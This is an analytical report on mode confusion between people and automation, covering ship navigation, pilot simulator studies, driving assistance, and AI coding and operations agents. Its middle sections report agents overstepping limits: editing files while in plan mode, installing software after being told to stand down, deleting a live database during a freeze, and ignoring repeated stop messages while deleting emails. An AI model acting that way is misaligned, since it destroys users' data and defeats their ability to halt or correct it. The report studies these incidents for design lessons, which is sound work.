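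The receiver did signal its new mode. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes a series of chirps lasting one second in total, followed by the letters SOL and DR on a screen about three inches high. SOL meant that the receiver had no valid satellite position, and DR stood for dead reckoning. The letters should have stayed on the screen for the rest of the voyage. All the watch officers testified that they had not seen them, though their testimony indicated that they knew what the letters meant and had seen them on other occasions. They apparently read the coordinates off the same screen every hour without noticing the letters.

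The officers seem to have relied on an alarm instead. The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded this alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also dead reckoning, from the same speed and heading sensors, the two positions were almost identical and the alarm could not sound. The officers probably took the lack of an alarm to mean that the satellite position was good. The receiver also had a switch for triggering an external alarm, but no alarm was connected to it.

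Other checks failed because they used the same data. The master required officers to plot the ship's position by hand each hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart always agreed with the electronic map. The chief officer saw a radar target where and when he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, and he took it for that buoy. It was probably another buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes.

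The second officer never saw the next buoy, but he told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He took no action when lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead. The master, reassured by the false report and the map, left the bridge about fifteen minutes before the grounding. By then, the officers' mistaken belief about the receiver's mode was affecting both what they told each other and how they interpreted what they saw.

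Even witnesses' testimony can be hard to reconcile with the physical evidence. The chief officer said that he had compared the GPS with Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart. The ship had been drifting for 28 hours by 17:00. If it drifted at a steady rate, the two positions should have differed by about 14 miles. The NTSB found no evidence that Loran-C had malfunctioned and concluded that the crew had not been deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

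The NTSB's list of missed clues also calls for some caution. Woods and Sarter point out in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998) that reviewers who know how an accident ended can easily see chances to prevent it. They also found that flight crews usually discover a wrong belief about the automation when the aircraft does something unexpected, and seldom from the displays. The officers of the Royal Majesty likewise learned the receiver's mode only after the ship had run aground.

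Those officers already knew what DR meant, so teaching it to them would have achieved little. They needed a better alarm, or training in what the existing one could not detect. The Asiana crew needed to understand HOLD correctly before a clearer display could help them.

The same problem occurred on at least one other ship. The Nautical Institute's *Cross Checking Positions* (2005) describes a ship whose electronic chart took its position from a GPS receiver that had lost its signal and begun dead reckoning. None of the navigators properly identified the change, although the ship carried a second, independent GPS receiver. The wind was slowly pushing the ship towards land.

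### Reports from Cursor users

Cursor's user forum contains several reports of agents that changed files while the user thought plan mode was on. The table compares four of these reports, which concern versions released between November 2025 and March 2026. It gives the users' accounts, and Cursor did not confirm every detail.

| Situation | Mode shown | What the user believed | What the model had been told | What the agent did |
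| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Choosing a heading for the plan | Not described, but the user said the mode switched automatically | Plan mode blocks edits until an explicit order | Not described | Carried out the whole plan |
| Planning changes to a deployment script | Changed from plan to agent without a click | Plan mode was still on | Plan mode was still active | Edited the script and committed the changes |
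| Debugging a crash | Plan | Plan mode was on and ruled out edits | Plan mode was active, so it must not edit | Edited a file and ran a build |
| Away from the desk | Not described | The plan was still waiting for approval | Plan mode was active, then an order to implement the plan | Created about 50 files |

The dispute over the heading, reported by Baumgarten, is the closest of the four to a user misreading a mode. His mistaken belief may still have matched the intended design, because Cursor's staff told him that the agent should not leave plan mode by itself unless his settings allowed it. When the problem happened again, he sent them the conversation's identifier. They could not reproduce the problem but later said that an update had fixed it.

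*PLAN mode UI button auto-switches to AGENT, chaos ensues* reports that the mode indicator itself changed. The user had told the agent to "just put the sed commands in the deploy-local script", which could have meant changing the plan or editing the script. If the button did switch, it may have correctly shown what the agent could do, while the user's belief and the model's reminders were out of date. If it did not, the agent disregarded its instructions. The user declined to supply a screenshot or a conversation identifier, so the thread does not establish which happened. Cursor's staff called it a known issue with plan mode.

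In *Another PLAN-mode disaster*, a user debugging a crash let the agent make a test change, switched back to plan mode and then sent it the crash output. The agent kept editing, although the button and the model's instructions both indicated plan mode. The user was right about which mode the agent was in. If he was mistaken about anything, it was enforcement, because he expected the button to prevent edits and the software allowed them.

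The user who was away from his desk returned to find that the agent had already carried out the plan. According to *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, the agent said he had ordered it to implement the plan, which he denied. The agent's context contained such an order, worded as if he had sent it. If Cursor's software inserted the message, the agent was following what looked like a genuine instruction. Cursor's staff thought his absence ruled out an accidental click, but a click just before he left could have had the same result.

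The agent wrote much of the text in the last three reports, including explanations of its own behaviour, such as "debugging momentum" in the debugging case. These explanations are weak evidence, because a language model asked why it did something writes a plausible answer from the text of the conversation. It has no record of the computation that produced the earlier action. Nothing in these reports suggests that the agent could inspect Cursor's internal code, either. In the case of the absent user, the agent listed four possible causes and chose a fault in the planning tool as the most likely. Cursor's staff called this analysis "extremely helpful" but did not confirm it.

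The passages in which an agent quotes messages or lists its actions are more useful, because Cursor could compare them with its stored records. Cursor needed a conversation identifier for this, and only Baumgarten provided one in these four threads.

There may also be fewer affected people than reports, because the same person may have written the last three. Those three share an operating system version and a distinctive angry style, and two of them also list the same release of Cursor.

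### An agent that installed software after a stand-down

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a similar but much better documented misunderstanding. A university laboratory was running six AI agents. One handled daily operations and had unrestricted command-line access, and another reviewed the work of the rest. The laboratory's principal investigator asked both agents about a software tool for developers. The operations agent recommended installing it immediately, but the reviewing agent objected and the investigator agreed to wait. The reviewing agent then told the operations agent to stand down, and the operations agent acknowledged the message.

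Six hours later, the investigator forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion. He asked the operations agent whether it had any insights from the day, and it presented the tool as the answer to a configuration problem. He replied "continué", by which he usually meant "keep talking". The agent answered that it would proceed with his approval and began the installation in the same turn, before he could reply.

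The first installation attempt stopped at a prompt that required a person's answer. The agent ran the command again with an option that answers yes automatically. This installed 107 components and overwrote the registry that listed the agent's 17 original skills. The agent then installed a package system-wide and tried to run a command that required administrator rights, but the computer blocked it. Twelve minutes after the exchange began, the investigator asked the agent what it was installing and told it to stop, and it did.

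The stand-down was an instruction that no software enforced. Two of the agent's other instructions were in tension, one to ask first about anything uncertain and one to be resourceful before asking. Cuadros and Maiga suggest that the general encouragement to act outweighed the specific prohibition once the forwarded thread had made the tool prominent again. They offer this as a description of the failure and do not claim to have shown its cause.

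The investigator's question shows that he had not expected an installation, but not whether he thought the stand-down technically blocked one or simply trusted the agent to obey. He would have had little warning from experience, because the system had run with the same access for about two weeks and its logs showed no comparable incident. The Royal Majesty's officers had a much longer record to rely on, since their GPS had worked well for three and a half years.

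Cuadros and Maiga reconstructed the events from interaction logs, command history, messages between the agents, configuration files and a later inspection of the computer. They also questioned the agent afterwards, but treated its answers only as a retrospective account. Their evidence about the agent's actions is therefore much stronger than that of the forum reports. The inspection also helped measure the damage, because the reviewing agent had found the system-wide package after 18 hours but missed the 107 components and the damaged registry, which were found only days later.

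### Two deletions and the limits behind them

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's live database during a declared freeze on code and actions, even though the founder had repeatedly told it not to make changes. The agent later wrote that it had deleted the database "without permission during an active code and action freeze". *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case in a study of incident reports.

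The agent's statement reads like an admission that it knew about the freeze and broke it anyway. Like the Cursor agents' accounts, it was written after the event. Even if it is accurate, it only describes what the agent had been told, so it isn't evidence of what the founder believed.

The founder may have thought that declaring a freeze locked the database, in which case he mistook a stated limit for an enforced one. He may equally have known that the freeze depended on the agent's obedience and expected it to obey. He repeated the instruction, which slightly favours the second reading because someone who believes a lock is in place has less need to keep asking, though people also repeat instructions for emphasis. Messages sent before the deletion could help settle this, particularly if he had asked what the freeze prevented or had put off making a backup because of it.

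Wang and colleagues regard a prohibition typed into a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against its other instructions. This can be easy to miss when the prompt says "freeze," which sounds like a state of the system. The wording "please don't change anything" is more obviously a request.

The second deletion happened in 2026, when an agent called OpenClaw began deleting emails in bulk from the Gmail inbox of a director of alignment at Meta. She told it to stop several times from her phone, but it continued until she got to her computer and ended the program. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

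Wang and colleagues recount her attempts to stop the agent but not the instructions she had given it beforehand, so it is unclear from their account whether she had told it to ask first, or whether she believed the software would enforce such a limit. They do show that a stop message sent from her phone did not have its intended effect. If she expected the message to halt the program, she was wrong about how she could control the agent, which is a separate matter from what it was permitted to do.

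Given her job, she probably knew that agents can disregard instructions. But she could not have worked out from that how this agent handled messages that arrived while it was working.

In another incident, a Cursor agent doing routine work for a company called PocketOS erased the company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. The agent used an access token that had been issued for managing internet domains but could also be used to delete live data. Someone who knew the agent's mode but thought the token covered only domains would have been wrong about the agent's permission state.

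### A taxonomy of 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues drew these cases from two public collections of AI incidents, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for the names of agent products, for an "agentic" tag and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they checked 950 candidates against the linked news stories and other sources. They kept 695 in which a deployed agent had caused a failure or harm through its interaction with people.

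Two of the researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 of these incidents, chosen at random, and grouped the descriptions into types. The team revised the types over more than sixteen rounds and ended with twelve types, and an incident could belong to several. The two researchers separately classified 139 incidents to test the definitions. Their agreement on the types ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

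They also divided the incidents by autonomy. In 453 cases, the user was involved in each of the agent's contributions. In the other 242, the agent took the lead while the user delegated, approved or observed. All twelve types occurred in both groups. Three of the types are closely related to mode confusion.

| Type | Definition | Incidents | With the agent in the lead |
| :--- | :--- | ---: | ---: |
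| Limited visibility | The user cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 38 | 19 |
| Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated | 261 | 91 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or hand control to a person does not work | 42 | 17 |

Limited visibility comes closest to a loss of mode awareness. In one example, a user asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. However, limited visibility is defined by what the user can see of the agent's work, and a user who cannot see that work may still know exactly what the agent is permitted to do.

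Boundary violation is the largest of the twelve types, with more than a third of the incidents, but it combines two problems that an analyst of mode confusion needs to separate. The researchers originally had another group for incidents in which users could not tell what an agent could access or do on their behalf. They merged it into boundary violation, reasoning that in both cases the agent went beyond what users understood they had delegated. The 261 incidents therefore include cases where the agent overstepped a limit the user understood correctly and cases where the user was mistaken about the limit.

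The type also includes incidents unrelated to permissions, such as an image generator that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional photograph. In another example, OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen eggs after a journalist asked it to find cheap ones. This is closer to a dispute about permission, but the journalist's complaint that it had bought them "all on its own" doesn't make clear whether he thought the agent was unable to buy without asking.

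Separating these cases would have been difficult with the available sources. The classification uses observable evidence and avoids inferring what people were thinking, which makes it more reliable but leaves out the user's belief. The two collections do not record how autonomously an agent was running, how many actions it took after the last human input or whether it had to stop for approval. A later reader therefore usually cannot reconstruct the permission mode or compare it with what the user believed.

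The email deletion is one of the 42 intervention and handoff failures. This type includes only failures that happen after somebody has recognised a problem, so it excludes cases where users never tried to intervene because they wrongly expected the agent to stop and ask. A transfer of work between two agents, or between a laptop and a phone, counts only if it was a failed attempt to restore human control.

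### Why the counts do not give a rate

One well-documented incident is enough to prove that a failure can happen, and a detailed record can show how it happened. The Royal Majesty report explains why an alarm did not sound for a day and a half. The laboratory's logs show an agent treating an ambiguous word as consent. A designer can act on either finding without knowing how common the problem is.

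Incident collections can't show how common mode confusion is, because they don't record how many sessions could have produced it. Counts of failures drawn from them are also incomplete. Wang and colleagues checked a random 280 of the records their search had excluded and found 23 that belonged in the study. If the other excluded records were similar, the search missed about 230 incidents in these two collections alone. The collections also depend largely on what journalists chose to cover. The researchers warn that their counts describe the published record, not how often each failure occurs in use.

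Recorded incidents are also unusual in how they ended. Woods and Sarter describe a funnel in aviation. Simulator studies reveal many breakdowns between crews and automation. The same breakdowns occasionally occur on real flights, mostly without serious consequences, and only a few contribute to an accident. A study that starts from accidents therefore leaves out most of these breakdowns.

For AI agents, the missing cases probably include most mistaken beliefs that did no harm. A user who thinks plan mode blocks edits will have nothing to report if the agent never attempts one. Cases where the agent did less than the user expected are likely to be missing too. A user might leave an agent to work overnight and find that it had been waiting at an approval prompt since the first minute. The user loses a night's work, but this is less likely to attract press coverage than a deleted database.

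## Experiments with pilots and computer users

In an experiment, the researcher decides which mode the machine is in and when it changes. If a participant names a different mode, or predicts something the machine will not do, the researcher knows the belief is false. The researcher also knows how many people faced the same situation and got it right, which incident collections leave out. But people in a simulator know that someone is watching them, and the researcher has chosen the situations they face.

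### Questions during a simulated flight

Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen of them already flew the aircraft for an airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six were about to finish their training on it. An instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control, and an observer recorded each pilot's actions on a prepared sheet that listed the likely courses of action.

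The researchers had already surveyed pilots and watched training sessions to find out which parts of the flight management system caused trouble, and they built the flight around those parts. Some events, such as the loss of a radio signal, took place in the simulator. Others were hypothetical, and in quiet moments the researchers asked what the pilot would do in a given case or which mode the display would show next. They asked most of these questions during the flight to find out whether pilots could apply what they knew, since a pilot who can recite a fact about the system may still fail to use it.

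In one question, Sarter and Woods asked the pilots how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. During the takeoff roll, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward to takeoff power. Below 64 knots, it pushes them forward again if the pilot pulls them back. At 64 knots, it switches to a mode in which it stops moving the levers and the pilot can move them freely. A pilot abandoning the takeoff at 40 knots therefore has to disconnect the autothrottle, but 16 of the 20 left out that step. The procedure they described would have worked in the mode that starts at 64 knots.

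When the researchers then asked about the autothrottle directly, three of the 16 realised what they had missed. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand. Of the four who had answered correctly at once, one believed that disconnecting the autothrottle was simply standard procedure and did not know what would happen if it stayed connected. Someone who watched only this pilot's actions would have thought the pilot understood the mode.

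The table gives the results for this question and four others.

| What the pilots had to explain or predict | Correct answer | Answers from the 20 pilots |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| How to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots | Disconnect the autothrottle as well as pulling the levers back | 4 included the disconnection and 16 did not |
| Which autothrottle modes the display shows during the takeoff roll | "N1" while the autothrottle sets the power, then "THR HOLD" | 5 named both, 12 named one and 3 named neither |
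| When the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | Below 2,000 feet, with the autothrottle armed | 5 knew the altitude, 8 knew only that it depended on altitude, and 7 did not know or were wrong |
| How to leave the approach mode once the aircraft is following the radio beams to the runway | Any of three methods | 3 knew all three, 3 knew two, 7 mixed methods that work with ones that do not, and 7 knew none |
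| How the system controls speed in two types of programmed descent | A different way in each type | 9 knew it for one type and 8 for the other |

The question about the approach mode matters because air traffic control may order a sudden turn to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot would have no time to try several methods. Six pilots thought pressing the approach button again would switch the mode off. They knew which mode the aircraft was in but were wrong about how to get out of it.

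Pilots also made mistakes while flying. Five of the six trainees and two of the experienced pilots entered a new target, such as an altitude, without switching on the mode that would use it, 11 times in all. In four cases, the pilot had started the manoeuvre in a simpler mode, planning to switch modes after entering the data, and then forgot. Sarter and Woods suspected that the layout was a cause, because pilots typed most of these targets on one panel and switched on the mode with a button on another. Eight pilots selected the approach mode without first lowering the target altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

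Late in the flight, the researchers cut the glideslope, the radio beam that guides the aircraft to the runway. The main display showed the loss by removing a pointer and the steering bars. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the instrument. The researchers did not time the delays precisely, but concluded that taking something off a display is a poor way to warn people.

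Experience made a clear difference in only three of the tasks. One involved an indirect mode change, in which the system switches to another mode to protect the airspeed if the pilot sets too steep a climb. Nine of the 14 experienced pilots could say what would happen, but none of the trainees could. The two groups did about equally well on most of the other difficult questions. Sarter and Woods suggest that airline flying corrects few of these gaps in knowledge because pilots rely on a few familiar methods and seldom meet situations that would expose a gap. When they do, the displays give little feedback.

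Some of the pilots had not known that there were gaps in their understanding. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said afterwards. The problems were more numerous and more serious than pilots' answers to earlier surveys had suggested, which is a reason to be cautious about any survey that asks people how well they understand a system.

The results do not show how often pilots are confused on ordinary flights. The researchers chose situations they expected to be hard, and fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing a route. Pilots may also act differently in flight from how they answer a hypothetical question. In a real aborted takeoff, some of the 16 might have felt the levers moving forward again and disconnected the autothrottle then. Sarter and Woods doubted that the two who said they would hold the levers back would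 actually do so, because someone who does not know that the levers will move has no reason to hold them.

### Whether pilots look at the mode display

Asking pilots about the autothrottle prompts them to think about it, so Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens recorded where pilots looked instead, in an experiment published in 2007. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a set of slides from a talk by one of the researchers, describes the set-up. Twenty pilots from two US airlines, half of them captains, flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles. All of them flew only that type of aircraft. An experimenter sat in the second seat, and changes to the runway, route, altitude and speed forced the pilots to keep adjusting the automation. After the flight, the pilots took a test on how the automation's modes worked.

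The 747 lists its active modes at the top of the main flight display and draws a green box around a new one for ten seconds. Airlines often train pilots to notice each change and call it out. Mumaw, Billman and Feary, in *Analysis of Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, give the results from the experiment's project report. The pilots did not look at the new mode within 20 seconds in the following share of cases:

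| Type of mode change | Not looked at within 20 seconds |
| :--- | ---: |
| Made by the pilot | 34% |
| Made by the system, and expected | 31% |
| Made by the system, and less expected | 40% |

Pilots checked mode changes they had made themselves no more reliably than automatic changes they expected. They may have treated pressing the button as proof that the mode had engaged, although the mode display is elsewhere and the system can refuse a selection. The higher figure for less expected changes fits the argument that pilots look when they think a change is due. But the difference is only nine percentage points, and it is hard to say how much of it was chance without knowing the number of changes in each group.

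The pilots spent about 2 percent of their viewing time on the mode display, both during takeoff and during an approach on autopilot. During the approach, they spent 14 percent on the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level. A pilot can read a mode label at a glance, so a low share is not a failing in itself, but it means that a pilot will rarely happen to be looking at the label when it changes.

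Mumaw and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Björklund and others that gave a similar result. Six crews each flew a 737 simulator from Amsterdam to London twice. The eye tracker captured usable data for 418 mode changes, and the pilots did not look at 40 percent of them within 20 seconds. Company policy required them to check the display after each change and then announce the new mode. They made 146 announcements for 521 changes, and in 114 of these the pilot spoke before looking. So most announcements stated what the pilot expected the display to show, although a listener would have taken them as evidence of a check.

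According to *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), Boeing researchers reported that 30 to 40 percent of mode changes go "undetected". This figure probably comes from the 747 experiment, since Boeing took part in it and the range found there is almost the same. If so, "undetected" is too strong, because the experiment measured whether pilots looked within 20 seconds. A pilot who didn't look in that time might still catch a change in peripheral vision or notice it later from the way the aircraft flies.

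### Looking at a mode without understanding it

Pilots can look at the right label and still miss its meaning. During the cruise, the 747 pilots ended up in a mode called VNAV ALT, which keeps the aircraft at its current altitude. The aircraft has to be in VNAV PTH to begin its descent automatically at the planned point. The display showed the mode correctly, and the pilots had plenty of time to change it.

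Only four of the 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was in VNAV PTH before the descent point. Nine of the others looked at "VNAV ALT" and did nothing. The remaining seven either never looked at it or did so while the eye tracker was losing data. Many of the pilots who missed the descent were surprised that the aircraft stayed level.

In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman offer two explanations for the nine pilots. The pilots may not have registered which version of VNAV was active, since the two labels differ only in their last three letters. Or they may have read the label correctly but not known that this version would not start the descent, a gap in knowledge like the Asiana crew's about HOLD. Eye tracking cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the researchers also tested the pilots' knowledge of each version after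 the flight.

The experimenters also falsified the mode display three times during each flight, showing a mode that made no sense for that phase and leaving it there for several minutes. This gave the 20 pilots 60 chances to spot an error. The eye tracker recorded them looking at the false label on 31 of these occasions, but a pilot called it out as wrong only once.

Whether the other 30 count as mode confusion depends on what the experimenters changed. Mumaw's slides describe "artificial" changes to the display. If the aircraft itself stayed in its original mode, a pilot who ignored the false label still had a correct belief about the aircraft. These cases do show that the label had little influence on the pilots' beliefs even when they looked at it. The VNAV case is better evidence of confusion because the label was true and the aircraft then did something the pilots had not expected.

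Rosenkrans mentions a 1995 experiment in which researchers triggered changes of vertical mode that the pilots had not commanded. The display showed each change as usual, yet 11 of 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path. He gives few details about the method, so it is hard to tell how much the deviations came from not seeing the change and how much from not knowing what to do about it.

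### Comparing the true mode with a stated belief

Mumaw and Billman break the pilot's task into looking at the information, taking it in, understanding it, predicting what the aircraft will do, and acting. Each measure of awareness covers only some of these steps, so they recommend combining several measures.

| Measure | What it can show | Main weakness |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Eye tracking | Whether the person looked at the mode display, and when | The person may be looking at it while thinking about something else |
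| Actions | Whether the person responded correctly to the mode | A correct action can come from habit |
| Remarks made during the task | What the person has noticed and how they interpret it | People do not mention everything they notice |
| Questions during the task | What the person believes at that moment | The question can draw attention to the mode |
| Questions after the task | What the person remembers believing | Memory is incomplete, and later events can change it |
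| Knowledge test | Whether the person knows what a mode does | It does not show which mode the person thought was active |

Mumaw and Billman suggest that a correct action may be the best single measure, because it normally requires all the earlier steps. The pilot who disconnected the autothrottle without knowing why is an exception, and shows why they also want to measure those steps.

To establish mode confusion, a researcher needs to know the true mode and ask the person which mode they think the machine is in and what they expect it to do next. Suppose the 747 is in VNAV ALT. A pilot who says "VNAV PTH" is wrong about the current mode. A pilot who says "VNAV ALT" but expects the aircraft to descend by itself knows the mode but is wrong about what it does. A pilot who answers both questions correctly and then forgets to change the mode has made a mistake without holding a false belief.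 A researcher who watched only the flight path could not tell these cases apart, because the aircraft would miss its descent in all three.

The timing of the questions also affects the answers. If the researcher waits until the aircraft has failed to descend, all three pilots will know that something is wrong and may work out the correct answer then. If the researcher asks beforehand, the question may lead the pilot to check the display, which could correct the belief the researcher wanted to measure. The researcher can avoid this by briefly hiding the display before asking, which is one of the options Mumaw and Billman list. The researcher can also ask each participant only once about a given mode, so that the first question does not prepare them for the next.

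### Preventing mode errors at a keyboard

The flight experiments exposed gaps in what pilots knew and noticed. In two earlier projects, researchers tried to reduce mode errors by giving users of ordinary computers a more noticeable signal of the mode.

In *Mode Errors*, Monk (1986) made the keys produce a different sound in each mode. People who heard the sounds made fewer mode errors than people who did not. Users hear such a sound as they press a key, without having to look at another part of the screen.

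Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton used a text editor with one mode for inserting text and another for commands. They counted a mode error each time a participant tried to type text in command mode or give a command in insert mode. Some participants switched modes from the keyboard and others with a foot pedal, and some in each group also saw a visual signal of the current mode. The pedal and the visual signal both reduced errors, and the pedal reduced them more.

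The pedal might have worked better only because it left the hands free for typing, so the researchers compared two pedals in a second experiment. Participants had to keep one pressed down to stay in insert mode, while the other stayed in position after a single press. People kept better track of the mode with the pedal they had to hold down, so the benefit came at least partly from the effort of holding it.

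Errors are easier to count with computer users than in a cockpit, because the computer records the mode at every keystroke and the experimenter knows what the participant is trying to type. The experimenter still has to infer what the participant believes. Someone who types a sentence in command mode probably thinks the editor is in insert mode, but may know the mode and be typing out of habit.

### What applies to AI agents

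The finding most likely to apply to agents is that people miss mode changes. The pilots were trained professionals whose job included monitoring the display, and a green box marked each change, yet they often did not look. A person using an agent usually has less training and may be doing other work at the same time. Such users are unlikely to notice a changed label in a status bar more reliably than the pilots noticed the box, especially if they did not ask for the change.

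The slow reaction to the lost glideslope suggests a related problem. When a session moves from manual to auto mode, the main change for the user is that most approval prompts stop. A user who misses the label would have to notice the absence of those prompts.

The advantage of the held pedal probably applies to agents, but only for short tasks. For instance, an agent could have permission to edit files without asking only while the user holds down a key. The user would be unlikely to forget the permission while holding the key, but nobody can hold a key through a background run. A permission that expires unless the user renews it would suit long tasks better. However, it would lack the constant physical reminder, and people might learn to renew it without thinking, so the pedal experiments do not show that it would work. Monk's sounds have a similar limit, because an agent can take dozens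 of actions between keystrokes.

The cockpit percentages should not be applied to agents. Every 747 pilot had the mode label in the same place and had learned to check it at certain points in the flight, so the researchers could say when a pilot should have looked. An agent's user may see the label in a terminal, an editor or a phone app, or not see it at all. Researchers also have a reasonable idea of what pilots ought to know because pilots share a syllabus, which an agent's users don't have.

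A researcher who adapted Sarter and Woods's questions to an agent would also have to choose them more carefully. The 737's autothrottle always behaves the same way at 40 knots, so the pilots' answers were clearly right or wrong. In auto mode, whether a command will run can depend on a classifier's judgement, so "will the agent ask before its next command?" may have no definite answer in advance. The researcher could instead ask about an action with a fixed outcome in each mode, such as an ordinary edit to a source file in the working folder.

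## Studies of drivers using driving assistance

In road studies, researchers watch people use automation in ordinary traffic, whereas in simulator studies they choose when difficult moments occur. Drivers also resemble users of AI agents more than airline pilots do, because anyone with a driving licence can switch on driving assistance without special training. But researchers have less control on the road and cannot, for example, make the automated steering switch off at the same bend for every driver.

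### When the car steers and the driver supervises

SAE International, which sets engineering standards, ranks driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 the car controls either its speed or its steering. At level 2, or partial automation, it controls both, but the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. At level 3 the driver may look away under certain conditions, but must take over when the car signals them to. Kurpiers, Biebl and colleagues argue in *Mode Awareness and Automated Driving* (2020) that drivers always need to know which system is active, because levels 2 and 3 give them different responsibilities.

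Speed control and steering are separate functions at level 2, and one can stop without the other. In the Tesla Model S that several research teams have tested, pressing the brake cancelled both, but turning the wheel against the automation cancelled only the steering. If a driver nudges the wheel to keep clear of a lorry, the car drops from level 2 to level 1, but the driver's foot is still off the accelerator and the speed has not changed. On a straight road, the car may stay in its lane for a few seconds. This is an indirect mode change, since the driver only wanted to move the car over.

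The table shows what can follow when the driver's belief and the actual state differ.

| Actual state | Driver believes: manual | Driver believes: speed control only | Driver believes: speed control and steering |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Manual | Correct | Nobody controls the speed | Nobody controls the speed or steers |
| Speed control only | Driver and car both control the speed | Correct | Nobody steers |
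| Speed control and steering | Driver and car both do everything | Driver and car both steer | Correct |

The cells above the diagonal are the dangerous ones, because no one is doing one of the tasks. Novakazi et al. (2025) describe drivers who made the opposite mistake, thinking a level of automation was off when it was active.

Driving assistance systems respond differently when the driver steers, depending on the manufacturer. Ford and Nissan have sold systems that keep centring the car while the driver steers within the lane, whereas in Tesla and General Motors designs the driver's steering interrupts the assistance. Someone who changes from one make to another can carry over a belief that was true of the old car. Some drivers are unsure whether their car has a particular assistance feature at all. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) study how drivers come to believe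 that it does.

*Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Dutch government, traces mode confusion to three kinds of mistake. A driver can misread what the car is doing, for instance by taking a loss of speed on a hill for the cruise control reacting to traffic. A driver can misunderstand how a function works, for instance by not knowing that the emergency brake detects only vehicles. Or a driver can fail to see the risk in relying on a function, and look away before a merge that the car cannot handle. An observer would find it hard to tell this last mistake from deliberate risk-taking.

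### Twenty-one drivers on a public highway

In 2020, Wilson and others published a study of driver trust and mode confusion. Researchers observed 21 people driving a Tesla Model S on a public highway in normal traffic. Before and after the drive, the participants answered questions about how far they accepted the technology. Afterwards they also rated their engagement, workload and sense of safety in manual and automated driving, and the researchers interviewed them about their attitudes and what they had done at the wheel.

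The drivers often switched off the automation by accident because they had trouble with the physical controls. Sometimes they still believed the car was driving itself when they had become responsible for part or all of the driving. Van der Ploeg and colleagues report that in these episodes the participants thought the car was at level 2, but it was either controlling only its speed or doing nothing. In the table, these are the two cases where nobody steers.

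Drivers seldom discovered their mistake from the display. They often found out because a researcher told them or because the car did something they did not expect. One 51-year-old man noticed that he was having to steer to keep the car in its lane, concluded that it was not steering itself, and only then "realized that the dash didn't have the large blue icon" that marks the automation as active. Wilson and others blamed the confusion partly on weak cues, both when the mode changed and afterwards.

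The observed cases are probably an undercount, because researchers could have missed a driver who held a false belief for ten seconds and corrected it silently. It is even harder to establish how long these beliefs last. When a researcher in the car speaks up, the episode ends, so its length depends on how soon the researcher spoke. The researcher could hardly have stayed quiet to get a better measurement, since the driver might have let go of the wheel.

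Despite their confusion, the participants trusted the car more and felt safer with it after the drive than before. They felt less engaged under automation but reported no difference in workload or safety between the two ways of driving. They disliked the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel, and the researchers concluded from the drivers' behaviour that it was a poor measure of engagement. A driver can satisfy the sensor by resting a hand on the wheel, even while mistaken about whether the car is steering.

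An Australian trial had similar results. Austroads' *CAN Drive* describes how Seeing Machines, which makes driver-monitoring equipment, put 60 people in a Tesla Model S, 36 on a test track and 24 on public roads in Canberra. The trial's organisers report seeing inattention, distraction and mode confusion "many times". Drivers came to trust the system within an hour. Some of the drives may also be in the 2020 study, which used the same model of car and a similar number of drivers on public roads, so the two should not count as independent findings.

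### Confusion in alert and experienced drivers

Banks and colleagues (2018), in *Is partially automated driving a bad idea*, offer some evidence that these episodes are not due to carelessness. They filmed people driving a Tesla Model S on the road with Autopilot and sorted the behaviour in the videos into themes, which included mode error, complacency and too much trust. According to van der Ploeg and colleagues, the drivers frequently assumed that the car was in one mode when it was in another, although they were alert and wanted to stay in control. Telling them to pay attention would therefore have done little to prevent these mistakes.

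Unfamiliarity with the car does not fully explain mode confusion either. Mica Endsley, a researcher known for her work on situation awareness, kept a record of her own driving in a Model S for six months, and mode confusion was her most frequent problem. She attributed it to the layout of the controls. The lever for cruise control and automatic steering was directly below the turn signal, and several times the car sped up when she meant to change lanes.

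A driver who reaches for the turn signal and moves the lever below it has made a slip of the hand, and may have known the car's mode until then. The confusion starts afterwards, if the driver does not realise that the lever has changed the mode. A count of such events therefore mixes two problems that need different fixes. Relocating the lever would prevent the slip, while a clearer indication of each mode change would help with the false belief.

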